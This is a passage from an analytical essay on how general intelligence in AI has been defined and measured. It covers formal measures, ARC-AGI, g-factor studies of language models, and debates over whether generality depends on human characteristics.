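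*Extended Intelligence* (2022) goes further, arguing that any weighted set of tasks, even an infinite one, defines a single specific task, doing well on that set. A high score would then show skill at that task, not general intelligence. The logic is sound, but an agent that could earn high rewards across all computable environments would be general by anyone's standard, even if doing so counts as a single task. The objection is stronger against practical tests, which contain a limited number of tasks that somebody chose. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues more moderately that general intelligence is real, and consists of the ability to achieve many goals in many environments, but that reducing it to one scale always involves arbitrary choices.

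### Why nobody can compute it

Even after choosing a reference computer, nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because it depends on K, the length of the shortest program that describes each environment. Finding K means ruling out every shorter program. Running them all isn't enough, because some may never stop, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can identify all the programs that never stop. A search may therefore find shorter programs without establishing that it has found the shortest.

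Legg and Hutter do not consider this a fatal flaw, because they offer a definition and not a test. They compare it to defining a random sequence as one with no regularity of any kind. Nobody can check a sequence for every possible regularity, but if mathematicians defined randomness by a fixed list of checks, someone could build a patterned sequence that passed them all.

Legg and Hutter suggest a practical test that generates random programs describing environments and tries the agent in each. The test would use each program's own length in place of the length of the shortest program that describes the same environment. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) worked on how to build a test from a quantity that is "only asymptotically computable", meaning that a calculation can approach its value but never finish. It is unknown how people would score,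 but Legg and Hutter say humans might not do much better than some learning programs, because human brains are largely specialized for input from human senses.

### Goertzel's measure of breadth

Goertzel (2010), in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, wanted to bring the formula closer to real minds, which are partly general and partly specialized for their surroundings. His version let the researcher choose how much each environment and goal counts. A further version divided success by the computing resources the agent uses. He also proposed a separate measure, a "degree of generality" that would rigorously distinguish general from narrow AI.

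He sets out a formula for generality, which he also calls "intellectual breadth", in *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021). The calculation has four steps:

1. For each context, meaning an environment with a goal and a period of time, find the agent's success per unit of resources.
2. Multiply it by the weight of the context.
3. Divide each result by the sum of all the results. This gives each context's share, p, of the agent's total success.
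4. Calculate the entropy of the shares, −Σ p log₂ p. Entropy is zero when one context accounts for all the success and highest when every context contributes equally.

Suppose the two agents from the earlier example use equal resources and the three environments have equal weight. The specialist's shares are 1, 0 and 0, so its breadth is 0 bits. The generalist's shares are one third each, so its breadth is about 1.58 bits, the maximum for three contexts. With Legg and Hutter's weights instead, the generalist's shares become 8/13, 4/13 and 1/13 and its breadth falls to 1.24 bits, while the specialist's stays at 0.

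This reverses the result given by Υ because it ignores the level of performance. An agent that earned only 5 percent of the reward in each environment would have the same breadth as one that earned all of it. A measure of generality alone should treat these agents the same, because an agent can be general without performing well.

But the formula has odd consequences. If the generalist improves from 0.5 to 1 in one environment and gets no worse in the others, its breadth falls from 1.58 to 1.5 bits under equal weights. With Legg and Hutter's weights, an agent that earns an eighth of the reward in the simplest environment, a quarter in the next and all of it in the most complex has the maximum breadth of 1.58 bits, more than an agent that does equally well in all three. Breadth also depends on how the contexts are listed. If playing chess as White and playing it as Black count as two contexts,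 a pure chess program's breadth rises from 0 bits to 1.

### Generality as reliability on easy tasks

In *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (2021), Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues note that how general an agent looks can depend on how one groups tasks into domains. They avoid this problem, and the need to list contexts, by arranging tasks by difficulty. On their view, an agent with limited resources is fully general if it can do every task up to some level of difficulty, however low that level is.

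Their calculation starts from ψ(h), the proportion of tasks of difficulty h that the agent completes. The agent's capability, Ψ, is the area under the graph of ψ. To see where on the scale the successes lie, they calculate M, the integral of h · ψ(h), which grows as successes move toward harder tasks. Spread and generality follow from these two quantities:

S = √(2M − Ψ²) and Γ = 1/S

If an agent completes every task up to some difficulty and none beyond it, its spread S is zero and its generality Γ is infinite. For convenience, a rescaled version of generality runs from −1 to +1. An agent whose success rate is the same at every difficulty gets 0 on this scale.

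Imagine two games, each with an easy version (difficulty 0 to 1) and a hard version (difficulty 1 to 2). Three agents can each play two of these four versions, so each has an average score of 50 percent and a capability of 1.

| Agent | What it can play | Spread | Generality | Rescaled generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | Both games, easy versions only | 0 | Infinite | +1 |
| One-game expert | One game, both versions | 1 | 1 | 0 |
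| Erratic expert | Both games, hard versions only | 1.41 | 0.71 | −1 |

These results agree with the ordinary idea that a beginner at everything is more general than an expert at one thing. General agents are also predictable under this metric, since a fully general agent that can do a given task can do every easier task.

In the earlier example with three environments, however, the metric gives a surprising result if one treats complexity in bits as difficulty. The specialist counts as perfectly general because it succeeds at the easiest task and fails at the harder ones, while the generalist, which scores 0.5 on every task, gets a rescaled generality of 0. One reason is that the example has only one task at each level, and the metric can identify a specialist only if there are other easy tasks that it fails. Another is that complexity is not the same as difficulty. Legg and Hutter describe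 an extremely complex environment that is very easy because it gives the full reward whatever the agent does.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied the metric to people, other animals and machines. In one experiment, 48 people and 12 computer programs continued series of letters. Two programs that looked for arithmetic progressions were highly capable but less general than most of the people, because they solved some hard series that fit their method and missed easy ones that did not. From all their experiments, the researchers concluded that humans tended to be more general than other animals and the AI systems of the time. One exception was a set of problems that players learned by reward, on which simple learning programs were more general than people of similar capability.

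Such findings depend on the scale of difficulty. When the team examined 419 programs that classify iris flowers by species, the more capable programs were less general on one scale (a correlation of −0.32) and slightly more general on another (0.11). A different program was the most general on each scale. The researchers hope for a universal scale of difficulty, but without one, the metric replaces an arbitrary list of domains with an arbitrary ranking of tasks by difficulty.

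Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, want generality to replace intelligence as the basis for evaluating language models. They argue that a researcher can measure how broadly and reliably a model performs without assuming that an inner quality called intelligence explains the performance, or that a fixed set of tasks captures that quality. This separation is useful, but the formula they adopt, which they credit to Hernández-Orallo's team, differs from the original. They define spread by how far the difficulties of the tasks an agent succeeds at lie from their average. On that definition, the beginner and the erratic expert in the table have the same generality, because their successes fill bands of the same width. The original formula puts them at opposite ends of the scale, which fits the purpose better, since an agent that fails every easy task is not reliable.

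### Learning efficiency and the ARC-AGI tests

The measures so far reward success regardless of how the agent achieved it. A programmer could give an agent ready-made solutions for a billion simple environments, and it might then have a very high Υ without being able to learn anything. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that a benchmark score reflects skill, which developers can increase with enough training data. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills instead.

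In simplified form, a system's credit for a task is

skill reached × generalization difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

averaged over a chosen range of tasks. Generalization difficulty is how far the task goes beyond what the system has already met. Suppose that two programs reach the same standard at a new card game, one after 20 games and the other after 20 million. Their skill is equal, but the first is far more intelligent by Chollet's measure. A program that came with the winning strategy built in gets almost no credit, because it had nothing left to work out.

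Chollet's definition comes closer than a list of skills to Thórisson's emphasis on handling novelty. It also counts efficiency, so a system that could eventually learn anything, but only from enormous amounts of data, would score poorly. Whether efficiency should count depends on the purpose, since someone who wants to know what a machine will be able to do may care little how much data it took. Nobody can compute the quantities in Chollet's formula exactly either, because he defines them with a relative of Kolmogorov complexity.

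*Towards A Measure Of General Machine Intelligence* (2021) also uses generalization difficulty in its measure, the "g-index", and describes general intelligence as a continuous spectrum with four approximate levels. At a low level, a system handles small variations on a known kind of task, such as "Buy X stock every Y hours" with different stocks and times. At the highest level, it adapts to any amount of uncertainty, which the paper considered beyond the learning methods of 2021.

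Chollet's practical test is ARC, now called ARC-AGI. Its first two versions are colored-grid puzzles. The solver sees a few examples of a grid before and after some change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles limit the role of prior knowledge and experience, instead of trying to measure them, by requiring little knowledge and giving few examples. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with interactive environments.

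The AGI Society's review showed that by September 2026, GPT-6 Astra could come close to a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, usually with fewer actions than the median person. The action count matters most for Chollet's idea because it shows that Astra learned quickly within the test, but it leaves out everything the model learned in training. Astra's efficiency drops enormously if that training is counted too, which is essentially Bach's complaint about models that have to read the whole internet. A defender of the model could answer that people also start with a great deal from evolution and years of childhood. There is no agreed way to compare the two, so Astra learns new things as efficiently as people within the test, but whether it does so overall is an open question.

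Astra's near-perfect score depended on a setup that let the model keep its notes. The same model scored 37 points lower without them. A score on ARC-AGI-3 therefore measures a model together with its setup, and a low score may reflect the setup alone.

Dhar and colleagues doubt that puzzles like these measure anything useful in practice. They compared models' scores on the first two ARC-AGI versions with their ratings on LMArena, a site where users vote for the answers they prefer, and found that higher scores did not reliably go with higher ratings. However, users may prefer a model for its tone or formatting, so the mismatch does not show that ARC-AGI is the worse guide to generality.

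### Do AI models have a g factor?

Psychologists study general intelligence through statistics. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed the g factor to explain this. His work led to factor analysis, which starts with a table of scores with a row for each person and a column for each test. The researcher calculates how strongly each pair of tests correlates, then looks for a small number of factors that could produce those correlations.

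Principal component analysis, a simpler relative of this method, finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation between people. If five tests are unrelated, that sum captures 20 percent of the variation. It captures 60 percent if every pair of tests correlates at 0.5, and 100 percent if all five are perfectly correlated. For human mental tests, the figure is usually between 40 and 60 percent.

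One can run the same analysis with AI models in place of people and benchmarks in place of mental tests. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) collected published scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 language models released between February 2019 and December 2025. More than half of the possible scores were missing, because developers rarely report results on every test. Among the eight benchmarks with enough data, all 28 pairwise correlations were positive, and they averaged 0.82.

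Krakauer had complete scores for 19 models on five benchmarks covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and advanced science. A single component captured 90 percent of the variation in scores, far more than in people. But newer models are better at nearly everything, which inflates the correlations, much as testing toddlers together with adults would. When Krakauer removed the steady improvement over time from the scores, the figure fell to 77 percent. He also analyzed models from shorter periods separately.

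| Models | Number of models | Number of benchmarks | Variation captured by one component |
|---|---|---|---|
| All with complete data | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| The same, with the trend over time removed | 19 | 5 | 77% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 7 | 5 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 5 | 77% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer calls the common component G and interprets these figures as a rise and fall in G. While every laboratory was building larger models in much the same way, all abilities improved together. Later, some laboratories turned to models that reason at length before answering, while others turned to models that write code or use tools.

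The evidence for a common component is fairly good. The component was much stronger than in randomly shuffled data in every analysis that had enough models for the comparison, including those restricted to models released within about a year of each other. The evidence for the fall is weak because the 64 percent figure rests on four models, too few for a statistical test. Krakauer also acknowledges that he cannot confirm the second factor that seems to appear at that point. He notes that a benchmark becomes useless for this kind of analysis once leading models approach its maximum score, because their scores then hardly differ. Several of his benchmarks were reaching that point in 2024, so correlations might have weakened even if the models had not diverged.

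Krakauer also concludes that gains in one kind of ability come at the expense of another, because after he subtracts the common component, seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks are negative and the average is −0.24. But this average is not evidence of a trade-off, because the subtraction would produce it anyway. When five tests contribute about equally to a component, as these do, what remains of each model's scores has to add up to roughly zero, which forces the average correlation to about −0.25. The individual correlations are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlates with advanced science (0.59), and school arithmetic with programming (0.53), so models do seem to differ in their balance between these two pairs.

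A 2024 study by Ilić and Gignac avoids the problem of small numbers by analyzing 591 language models on 12 benchmarks. Krakauer reports that they found a general factor that accounted for about 66 percent of the variation. They interpreted this factor as achievement rather than general intelligence, similar to the accumulated knowledge that psychologists call crystallized intelligence. They found little sign of fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems.

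### A common factor is not a common ability

A factor of this kind describes differences between models and need not correspond to anything inside any one of them. Suppose ten companies each sell a bundle of five unrelated programs, for translation, chess, arithmetic, image recognition and weather forecasting, and the richer companies make better versions of all five. Scores on the five tasks would be correlated across the ten bundles, and a single component might capture 90 percent of the variation, even though the programs in each bundle have only a budget in common.

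Language models are not bundles of this sort, but several causes outside any one model could make their scores move together. Krakauer points out that they train on overlapping collections of text and that developers tune them to do well on known benchmarks. Godfrey Thomson made a similar point about people in 1916, arguing that different tests could correlate because each draws on a sample of many small abilities and the samples overlap, without any single ability behind them all. Krakauer therefore distinguishes a statistical G, which is only a regularity in the scores, from a mechanistic G, a shared process that produces them. He looked for signs of a mechanistic G by checking whether the same benchmarks grouped together in different periods. Only some did, and he calls the verdict mixed.

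A population of general individuals can also lack a common factor. A thousand copies of one very general model would produce no factor, because their results would not differ. In a less artificial case, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues gave 496 people a set of 23 mazes of varying difficulty. No single factor explained more than 12.3 percent of the variation in the results, yet some participants were highly general by the team's metric. Conversely, a population with a strong g can include a few extreme specialists. The researchers conclude that an individual's generality cannot be inferred from g.

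A fall in G therefore does not necessarily mean that models are becoming less general. Krakauer takes it as a sign that AI is not heading toward AGI, on the grounds that "general intelligence" in psychology means correlation between abilities rather than the number of abilities. But suppose one laboratory's models improve fastest at mathematics and another's at programming, while both improve at everything else and learn tasks that neither could do before. The correlations across models would weaken and G would fall, even though every model had become more general.

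## Whether general intelligence depends on human characteristics

Researchers can apply their measures of generality to people, dogs and programs, and most of the formulas include nothing specific to humans. Yet many definitions of AGI require a machine to match people. If general intelligence does not depend on human characteristics, those definitions require more than generality.

### The argument for independence

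The case that general intelligence does not depend on human characteristics has three premises and a conclusion:

1. General intelligence is a matter of how wide a range of things a system can learn to do, including unfamiliar things.
2. This range varies among animals and among people.
3. Nothing in that definition mentions a human body, human motives, the workings of a human brain or a human level of performance.
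4. Therefore a machine could have general intelligence while being unlike people in all these respects.

Voss defined general intelligence by what a system can learn rather than by how much it already knows, and he put animals on the same scale as people. Responses fixed by genes are at the bottom, animals that learn a good deal, such as dogs, are higher, and people are at the top. He aimed for roughly animal-level ability in the prototype he was building and left language, abstract thought and formal logic for later. He required the machine to have senses and some means of acting, but these could connect to a virtual world, so it needed no human body.

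Some evidence suggests that the range varies among species. Besides the LessWrong comparison with bees and beavers, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues found that people tended to be more general than other animals on their metric. *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), from MIRI, an institute that studies the dangers of advanced AI, gives the example that people can walk on the Moon and octopuses can't. The human brain did not evolve for the Moon, but the Moon is enough like the Earth that learning from experience still works there.

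Abilities also vary among people, and Yampolskiy (2020), in *Human ≠ AGI*, notes that only a tiny fraction of them can do cutting-edge research in quantum physics. He adds that humans can't do everything other animals can, because people can't learn to speak animal "languages", just as animals can't learn chess. Calling people more general than dogs therefore has to mean that people can do a much wider range of things, even though that range leaves out some things dogs can do.

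A definition of general intelligence that leaves out the human brain makes a non-human general intelligence conceivable, but it does not prove that anyone could build one. The definition of flying doesn't mention flapping, for example, but people could reasonably doubt that a heavy machine would fly without flapping until somebody built one that did. Language models are now the nearest thing to such a demonstration for non-human general intelligence, because they can do a great many things without bodies or an evolutionary history. But they learned from human writing, so they are probably less alien than a machine mind could be.

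A machine could also be general without reaching human level. Evolution gave people special equipment for walking, throwing stones and outwitting one another. A mind without this equipment might be weaker than a human mind overall but still able to learn a huge variety of things. Toner describes the first ChatGPT as below human level in most respects but clearly general, which roughly fits this possibility.

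Goertzel (2007) disliked the phrase "human level AI". He thought it set the goal too low, because he doubted that people are very intelligent compared with all possible minds. He also understood what "human-like" meant, but found "human level" "kind of poorly defined" for a mind radically unlike ours. For example, a machine might follow ten thousand conversations at once but be unable to learn to recognize a face. One can compare it with people on either task, but there is no obvious way to rank the whole machine above or below a person, although one can still ask how many kinds of task it can learn.

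### Are people general?

Some researchers go further and deny that people have general intelligence. Yampolskiy imagines a company that invites you to try its new AI. It fails when you ask it to multiply 317 by 913 and to memorize your phone number, and the company explains that the system is human-level AI and that most people can't do these things either.

Yampolskiy defines an agent as general if it can learn anything that another agent can learn. Existing programs can estimate what a speaker's face looks like from a voice recording, extract passwords from the sound of typing, and predict a person's age from a picture of the retina. He argues that no unaided person could learn to do these things efficiently, and that people are therefore not general. To show that a task is beyond everyone, he suggests estimating how fast people can process the necessary information and checking whether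 a 120-year lifetime would be enough.

Yampolskiy also quotes a thought experiment by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist. About a million nerve fibers run from each eye to the brain. In the thought experiment, someone cuts them in infancy and inserts a device that reconnects them in a random but fixed order. All the information would still reach the brain, but LeCun is sure that the child would never see as well as other people. Connections in the visual cortex are mostly local, and the device would send signals from neighboring points of the scene to distant parts of the cortex.

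François Chollet points out that people are good at finding the shortest route through a small number of points, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest point next. He also notes that they cope well with puzzles in two dimensions but are effectively helpless in four, and that they can't multiply ten-digit numbers in their heads, though they can with pencil and paper. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* similarly argues that people with computers, and people in organizations, come closer to general intelligence than individuals do, though they still have blind spots.

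These limits are real, but they rule out general intelligence only on Yampolskiy's definition, which equates "general" with "universal". By that standard, a mind that could learn everything people and dolphins can would not be general if a bat could learn one thing the mind couldn't. Yampolskiy accepts that people and other animals have "limited domain generality", which is close to what most other writers mean by general intelligence.

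His standard also has odd results. He argues that a single program combining the AI systems of 2020 would already have outperformed any individual person, on average, across all possible problems. He even infers from his definitions that AI will suddenly become superintelligent. Still, his argument supports the distinction between AGI and human-level AI, because a machine limited to learning what people can learn could be human-level but would be far from universal.

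### LeCun, Gopnik and Hassabis

Yampolskiy thinks a machine could be general although people are not, but LeCun concludes from the same limits that nothing could be. In an interview, LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), he says that people who talk about AGI really mean human-level AI, and that they wrongly assume human intelligence is general. He argues that if it were, a $30 gadget could not beat a person at chess. He objects only to the word "general", and has no doubt that machines will one day be as intelligent as people in all domains.

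The psychologist Alison Gopnik agrees that there is no general intelligence, "artificial or natural", according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*. She argues that different problems call for different abilities, which can interfere with each other. Young children learn quickly and flexibly because their minds are changing so fast, but this also makes them poor long-term planners. This trade-off is good evidence against a single ability that handles everything equally well, but weaker evidence against breadth, since a child who plans badly can still learn a language, a dance and the rules of a game.

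The dispute became public in December 2025. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that LeCun dismissed the concept on a podcast and said that people only seem general to themselves because they can't imagine the problems that lie outside their understanding. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialize to some degree, but he called brains "extremely general".

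In a theoretical argument, Hassabis described the human brain and today's large AI models as approximate Turing machines, which could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. This argument is too broad because a cheap home computer is also an approximate Turing machine; it could run any program given enough time and memory. Learning requires finding the right program, which is much harder than running one.

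His better reason is that people invented chess, science and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. This is direct evidence that human brains can handle a far wider range of tasks than evolution selected them for.

LeCun's chess example does not count against that evidence, because it concerns how well people perform rather than the range of things they can learn. People play chess badly compared with machines, partly because they can't hold enough possible moves in memory, but they can learn chess, Go, plumbing and Portuguese. Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided* (2025) reports that many researchers in AI and neuroscience similarly reply that people can be generalists without being the best at everything, especially compared with a calculator. The scrambled optic nerve and the four-dimensional puzzles support LeCun's argument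 better, because they concern what people can learn at all.

### The case for specialization

LeCun and three co-authors answered Hassabis in February 2026 in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They deny confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, because they think people have neither. They argue that even if brains are approximately Turing machines, which they doubt, people have limited time, memory and attention and can handle only "a tiny sliver of possible problems". They also argue that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards.

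Goldfeder and colleagues require a definition of AGI to be feasible, consistent and possible to assess, and find that popular definitions fail. But hardly any definition could pass their test. They call a definition infeasible if it covers every computable task, and inconsistent if it covers fewer, because then it isn't truly general. This treats "general" as meaning "covering everything", but people don't usually use the word that way, and a general store, for example, doesn't sell everything.

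They propose replacing AGI with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence". A system would have this if it could adapt to exceed people at any task people can do, and could also adapt to useful tasks people can't do. They would measure it by how fast the system learns new skills. Such a system would have general intelligence by most definitions, including Voss's. They also describe people as able to learn "a wide range of incredible things", which is very close to the premise about range in the argument for independence. Their disagreement with Hassabis is therefore largely about wording.

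They also make a claim about engineering that doesn't depend on what the word means. They think specialized systems will outperform broad ones, as AlphaFold did in predicting the shapes of proteins, because effort spent on one task is not available for another. They doubt that a system built both to predict protein shapes and to fold laundry would beat a specialist at either task. Voss accepted a version of this in 2002, when he wrote that Deep Blue would not have become chess champion if its designers had also made it able to learn language, direct air traffic and diagnose diseases.

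How much breadth hurts performance depends on how much the tasks have in common. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share a structure, although it can also hurt performance when they compete for the same capacity. GPT-6 Astra's success with both ARC-AGI-3 and formal proofs suggests that breadth can hurt performance less than Goldfeder and colleagues expect. A specialized system may still be best at proteins, but that would not make the broad system less general.

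### What the no-free-lunch theorem proves

LeCun and his co-authors also rely on the no-free-lunch theorem from the 1990s, according to which no learning method beats any other on average if all possible problems count equally.

For example, a learner might see the first two of three coin flips and guess the third. A learner who always predicts a repeat of the last flip is right in four of the eight possible sequences, and one who always predicts a change is right in the other four. Any other rule also gets four right, because each possible pair of first flips is followed by heads in one sequence and tails in another. Longer sequences don't help either. If all sequences are equally likely, the next flip is no easier to predict after a thousand heads in a row.

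In 2017 Chollet cited the theorem as proof that there is no such thing as general intelligence. MIRI's reply was that the real world is not like this, because the past is a guide to the future. The reply illustrates the point with four ways of predicting coin flips:

| Predictor | What it can learn |
|---|---|
| A fixed rule that always gives heads a 73 percent chance | Nothing, though it is perfect for one particular coin |
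| Laplace's rule | How often any given coin lands heads |
| A person | This, and also simple patterns such as heads, tails, tails, repeated |
| Solomonoff induction | Any pattern that a sufficiently short program can produce |

Laplace's rule estimates the chance of heads as

(heads so far + 1) ÷ (flips so far + 2)

After four heads and no tails, Laplace's rule gives tails a one-in-six chance. After a couple of hundred flips of a coin that lands heads 73 percent of the time, it does about as well as a rule fixed for that coin, and unlike that rule, it can adapt to a different coin. But if the flips repeat heads, tails, tails, Laplace's rule settles on a one-third chance of heads for every flip, while a person soon sees what comes next. Solomonoff induction, an ideal method that no real computer could run, would find patterns that people miss.

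Each predictor in the table is more general than the one above it, in any world with the kinds of regularities ours has. If the coin is fair, the predictors that learn lose little by looking for patterns. People rank third, but the ranking does not use them as a standard.

Other research supports MIRI's view of the theorem. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls the assumption that all observations are equally possible "misguided" in real-world situations. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) reports that real datasets contain a lot of regularity and so can be highly compressed, whereas almost all the data the theorem assumes cannot be. It also finds that neural networks favor simple patterns, and that a preference built into networks designed for images is useful even for tables of numbers. Chollet himself wrote in 2019 that the theorem's "every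 possible problem" does not match the tasks that matter in our universe, though he still considers people highly specialized.

The no free lunch theorem shows that every learner needs some assumptions about the world, so no learner is best at everything. Yampolskiy suggests that an AI could escape this limit by choosing among many algorithms, but a procedure for choosing among algorithms is itself an algorithm, so the theorem applies to it too. Nor does the theorem show that specialists are better than generalists, since the two do equally well across all possible problems.

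LeCun is right that people can learn only a tiny fraction of all possible tasks. Three nerve fibers that are each either on or off have 8 possible states, and there are 2⁸, or 256, ways to sort those states into two groups. A million fibers have 2^1,000,000 states, and the number of ways to sort them is 2 raised to that power. No physical machine has enough memory to represent more than a tiny fraction of these. But nearly all of them have no pattern, so the only way to learn one would be to memorize the answer for every state, and failing to do that is hardly a sign of narrowness.

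The scrambled optic nerve is different because scrambling preserves the pattern. Points close together in the scene still tend to change together, so a learner without the brain's built-in expectations could in principle work out the arrangement. If LeCun is right about the child, this is a real gap in what people can learn.

### Is generality relative?

*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) argues that calling a system an AGI has no definite meaning until someone specifies the tasks, how often each comes up, how to score performance and what resources the system may use. The paper lists nine requirements for an AGI, including breadth, adaptation and the ability to carry lessons from one task to another. Breadth means performing adequately on a large enough share of the tasks that come up, which is 95 percent if the tolerance for failure is 5 percent.

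Majumdar's first theorem is that a system can be an AGI relative to one distribution of tasks and not relative to another. The proof compares a world containing only a task that the system does well with a world containing only a task that it does badly. This shows very little beyond a gap in the definition, which doesn't require the tasks to be varied. A chess program would pass the breadth requirement in a world where chess was the only task, even though a single task can't test breadth.

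Majumdar's second theorem is supposed to show that "arbitrarily small" changes in the mix of tasks can stop a system from being an AGI, but the change in its proof is not arbitrarily small. The proof adds a task that the system fails and gives that task a probability above the tolerated failure rate, which breaks the breadth requirement. If the tolerance is 5 percent and the system already fails 2 percent of the time, it remains an AGI unless more than 3 percent of the probability moves to tasks that it fails. Only a system already at the limit could stop being an AGI through an arbitrarily small change.

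Majumdar also proves that a system's lowest average score over all possible mixes of tasks equals its score on its worst single task. This explains why no AGI could be independent of the mix. To do well on every mix, a system would have to do well at every task, which again means being universal. However, if one system does at least as well as another at every task, its average will be at least as high on every mix.

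The last major result is that no program can decide, for every possible system, whether that system is an AGI. The proof uses Rice's theorem, which concerns programs with no limit on their running time. Majumdar's systems all have fixed budgets, so the theorem probably doesn't apply. Even if it does, researchers could still test particular systems. Programmers, for example, know that many of their own programs will eventually stop, even though no program can decide this for every program.

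Majumdar sensibly argues that a claim about generality should specify the tasks, but that does not make generality depend on people. Speed is also relative, since a passenger can be still relative to a train and fast relative to the ground, but it does not depend on human characteristics. The tasks could be ones that matter to people or to octopuses, or they could be Legg and Hutter's computable environments.

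### Four readings of "general"

Much of this disagreement comes from the word "general", for which Wang distinguishes four meanings. The table sorts the positions above by these meanings. The placements are approximate because most of these writers did not use Wang's scheme.

| A general system can | Wang's example | Who relies on this reading | Do people qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve all problems | None | LeCun, as a target for criticism | No |
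| Solve all problems that people can solve | Language models, as a route to this goal | Writers who require AGI to match people | Together they do, but no individual does |
| Solve all computable problems | AIXI | Yampolskiy, and Hassabis in his Turing-machine argument | Not with limited time and memory |
| Try to solve all problems that it can represent | NARS | Voss comes closest | Yes |

Wang calls the first reading naive and says that no AGI research has aimed at it. He and Goertzel wrote in 2007 that an AGI need only have "the potential to solve any problem in any domain, given proper experience". Critics call the second reading anthropocentric, the third unrealistic and the fourth vague. Wang thinks that all but the first have their uses.

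All four readings contain the word "all", which fits poorly with the view that general intelligence comes in degrees. The fourth comes closest to fitting that view, because a system that can try any problem may succeed at few or most of them, and so can be more or less general. The argument that general intelligence is independent of human characteristics would still work with "many" in place of "all".

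Of the four readings, only the one based on problems that people can solve makes general intelligence depend on people, and it does so only in determining which problems are on the list. A machine could solve all of them without a human body, human motives or anything like a human brain.

### The case for a human yardstick

It still makes sense to compare machines with people, because people are the only example of general intelligence that most researchers accept, though some critics dispute even this example. Goldfeder and colleagues report that two prominent teams base their definitions of AGI on human abilities for this reason. Without an agreed example, it would be hard to tell whether a proposed measure of generality measured the right thing. For example, most researchers would reject a formula that ranked a thermostat above a person.

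Another reason is that somebody has to decide which tasks count. The regularities of the physical world rule out patternless tasks but leave an enormous number of others, most of which nobody cares about. Chollet therefore argues that researchers should measure progress in AI against human intelligence, because the range of human tasks is the only one they can meaningfully assess at present. Even Goldfeder and colleagues, who reject his conclusion, limit their goal to tasks that have "utility", which they don't define but which presumably means usefulness to people.

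These are reasons to measure machines by human standards, but they do not make general intelligence a human characteristic. Similarly, people measure the height of horses in hands, a unit based on the human body, even though height is not a human characteristic. People can choose the tasks in a test according to human interests, but that choice does not determine how a machine must do them or what else it can learn.

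Using humans as the standard for general intelligence also leads to predictable errors. It misses whatever people can't do, and human intuitions about difficulty are unreliable. Walking feels easier than chess, but engineers found chess much easier to automate. When Alan Turing proposed the imitation game, in which a machine imitates a person in conversation, he asked whether machines might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is "very different from what a man does". He thought this was a strong objection, but one that need not trouble anybody if a machine could play the game well. Passing the test shows that a machine can do something people do, but a machine that fails may still be able to learn many things, including some that its examiners can't.

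## What "human-level AI" means and how it can part from AGI

Anyone who calls an AI human-level is comparing it with people, and has to decide which people, on which tasks, with what tools, at what cost, and how to combine the results into one verdict. Most speakers leave some of these choices open. Aguilera Briones finds such gaps even in OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The charter does not specify how good the human workers are, what the machine may cost or how good its work has to be.

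### Which people

Human-level AI is usually defined by comparison with a typical person. The EA Forum's *Artificial intelligence* entry sets the standard as AI at least as intelligent as "the average or typical human". *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, uses "AGI" for a system at about the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. In *Taboo human level intelligence*, a LessWrong discussion, one reader took the phrase to mean the median person or perhaps the mean, which can be quite different. If five people score 60, 80, 90, 100 and 270 on a test, the median is 90 and the mean is 120, so a machine that scores 100 is above the median but below the mean. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports that one surveyed expert could not say what a "typical human" is.

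Other writers set a higher standard. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated individual as its standard, rather than the combined knowledge of all well-educated people. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* requires full AGI to perform at expert level on roughly all intellectual tasks, and reserves "superintelligence" for AI that outperforms human experts collectively.

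Genewein and colleagues also compare superintelligence with a hypothetical group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. They fix the date because people can do more with better tools, so the human level keeps rising. In the extreme case, people could match a superintelligence at anything by building one and asking it for the answer.

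In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose testing a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. They divide cognition into ten faculties, including memory, reasoning and social cognition, and would calculate what share of the sample an AI outperforms on each. They suggest that a system above the median on all ten would match the abilities of at least half the sample.

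That is true of each faculty separately but not of all ten together. If the faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would be below the median on all ten. Everyone else would beat a system just above the median on all ten in at least one faculty. Human abilities are correlated, so the real proportion is higher. But even if every pair of faculties correlated at 0.5 and scores were bell-shaped, only about one person in eleven would be below the median on all ten. Likewise, few people are above the median on all ten, so a system that was would be an unusually good all-rounder by human standards.

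### Tasks, tools and costs

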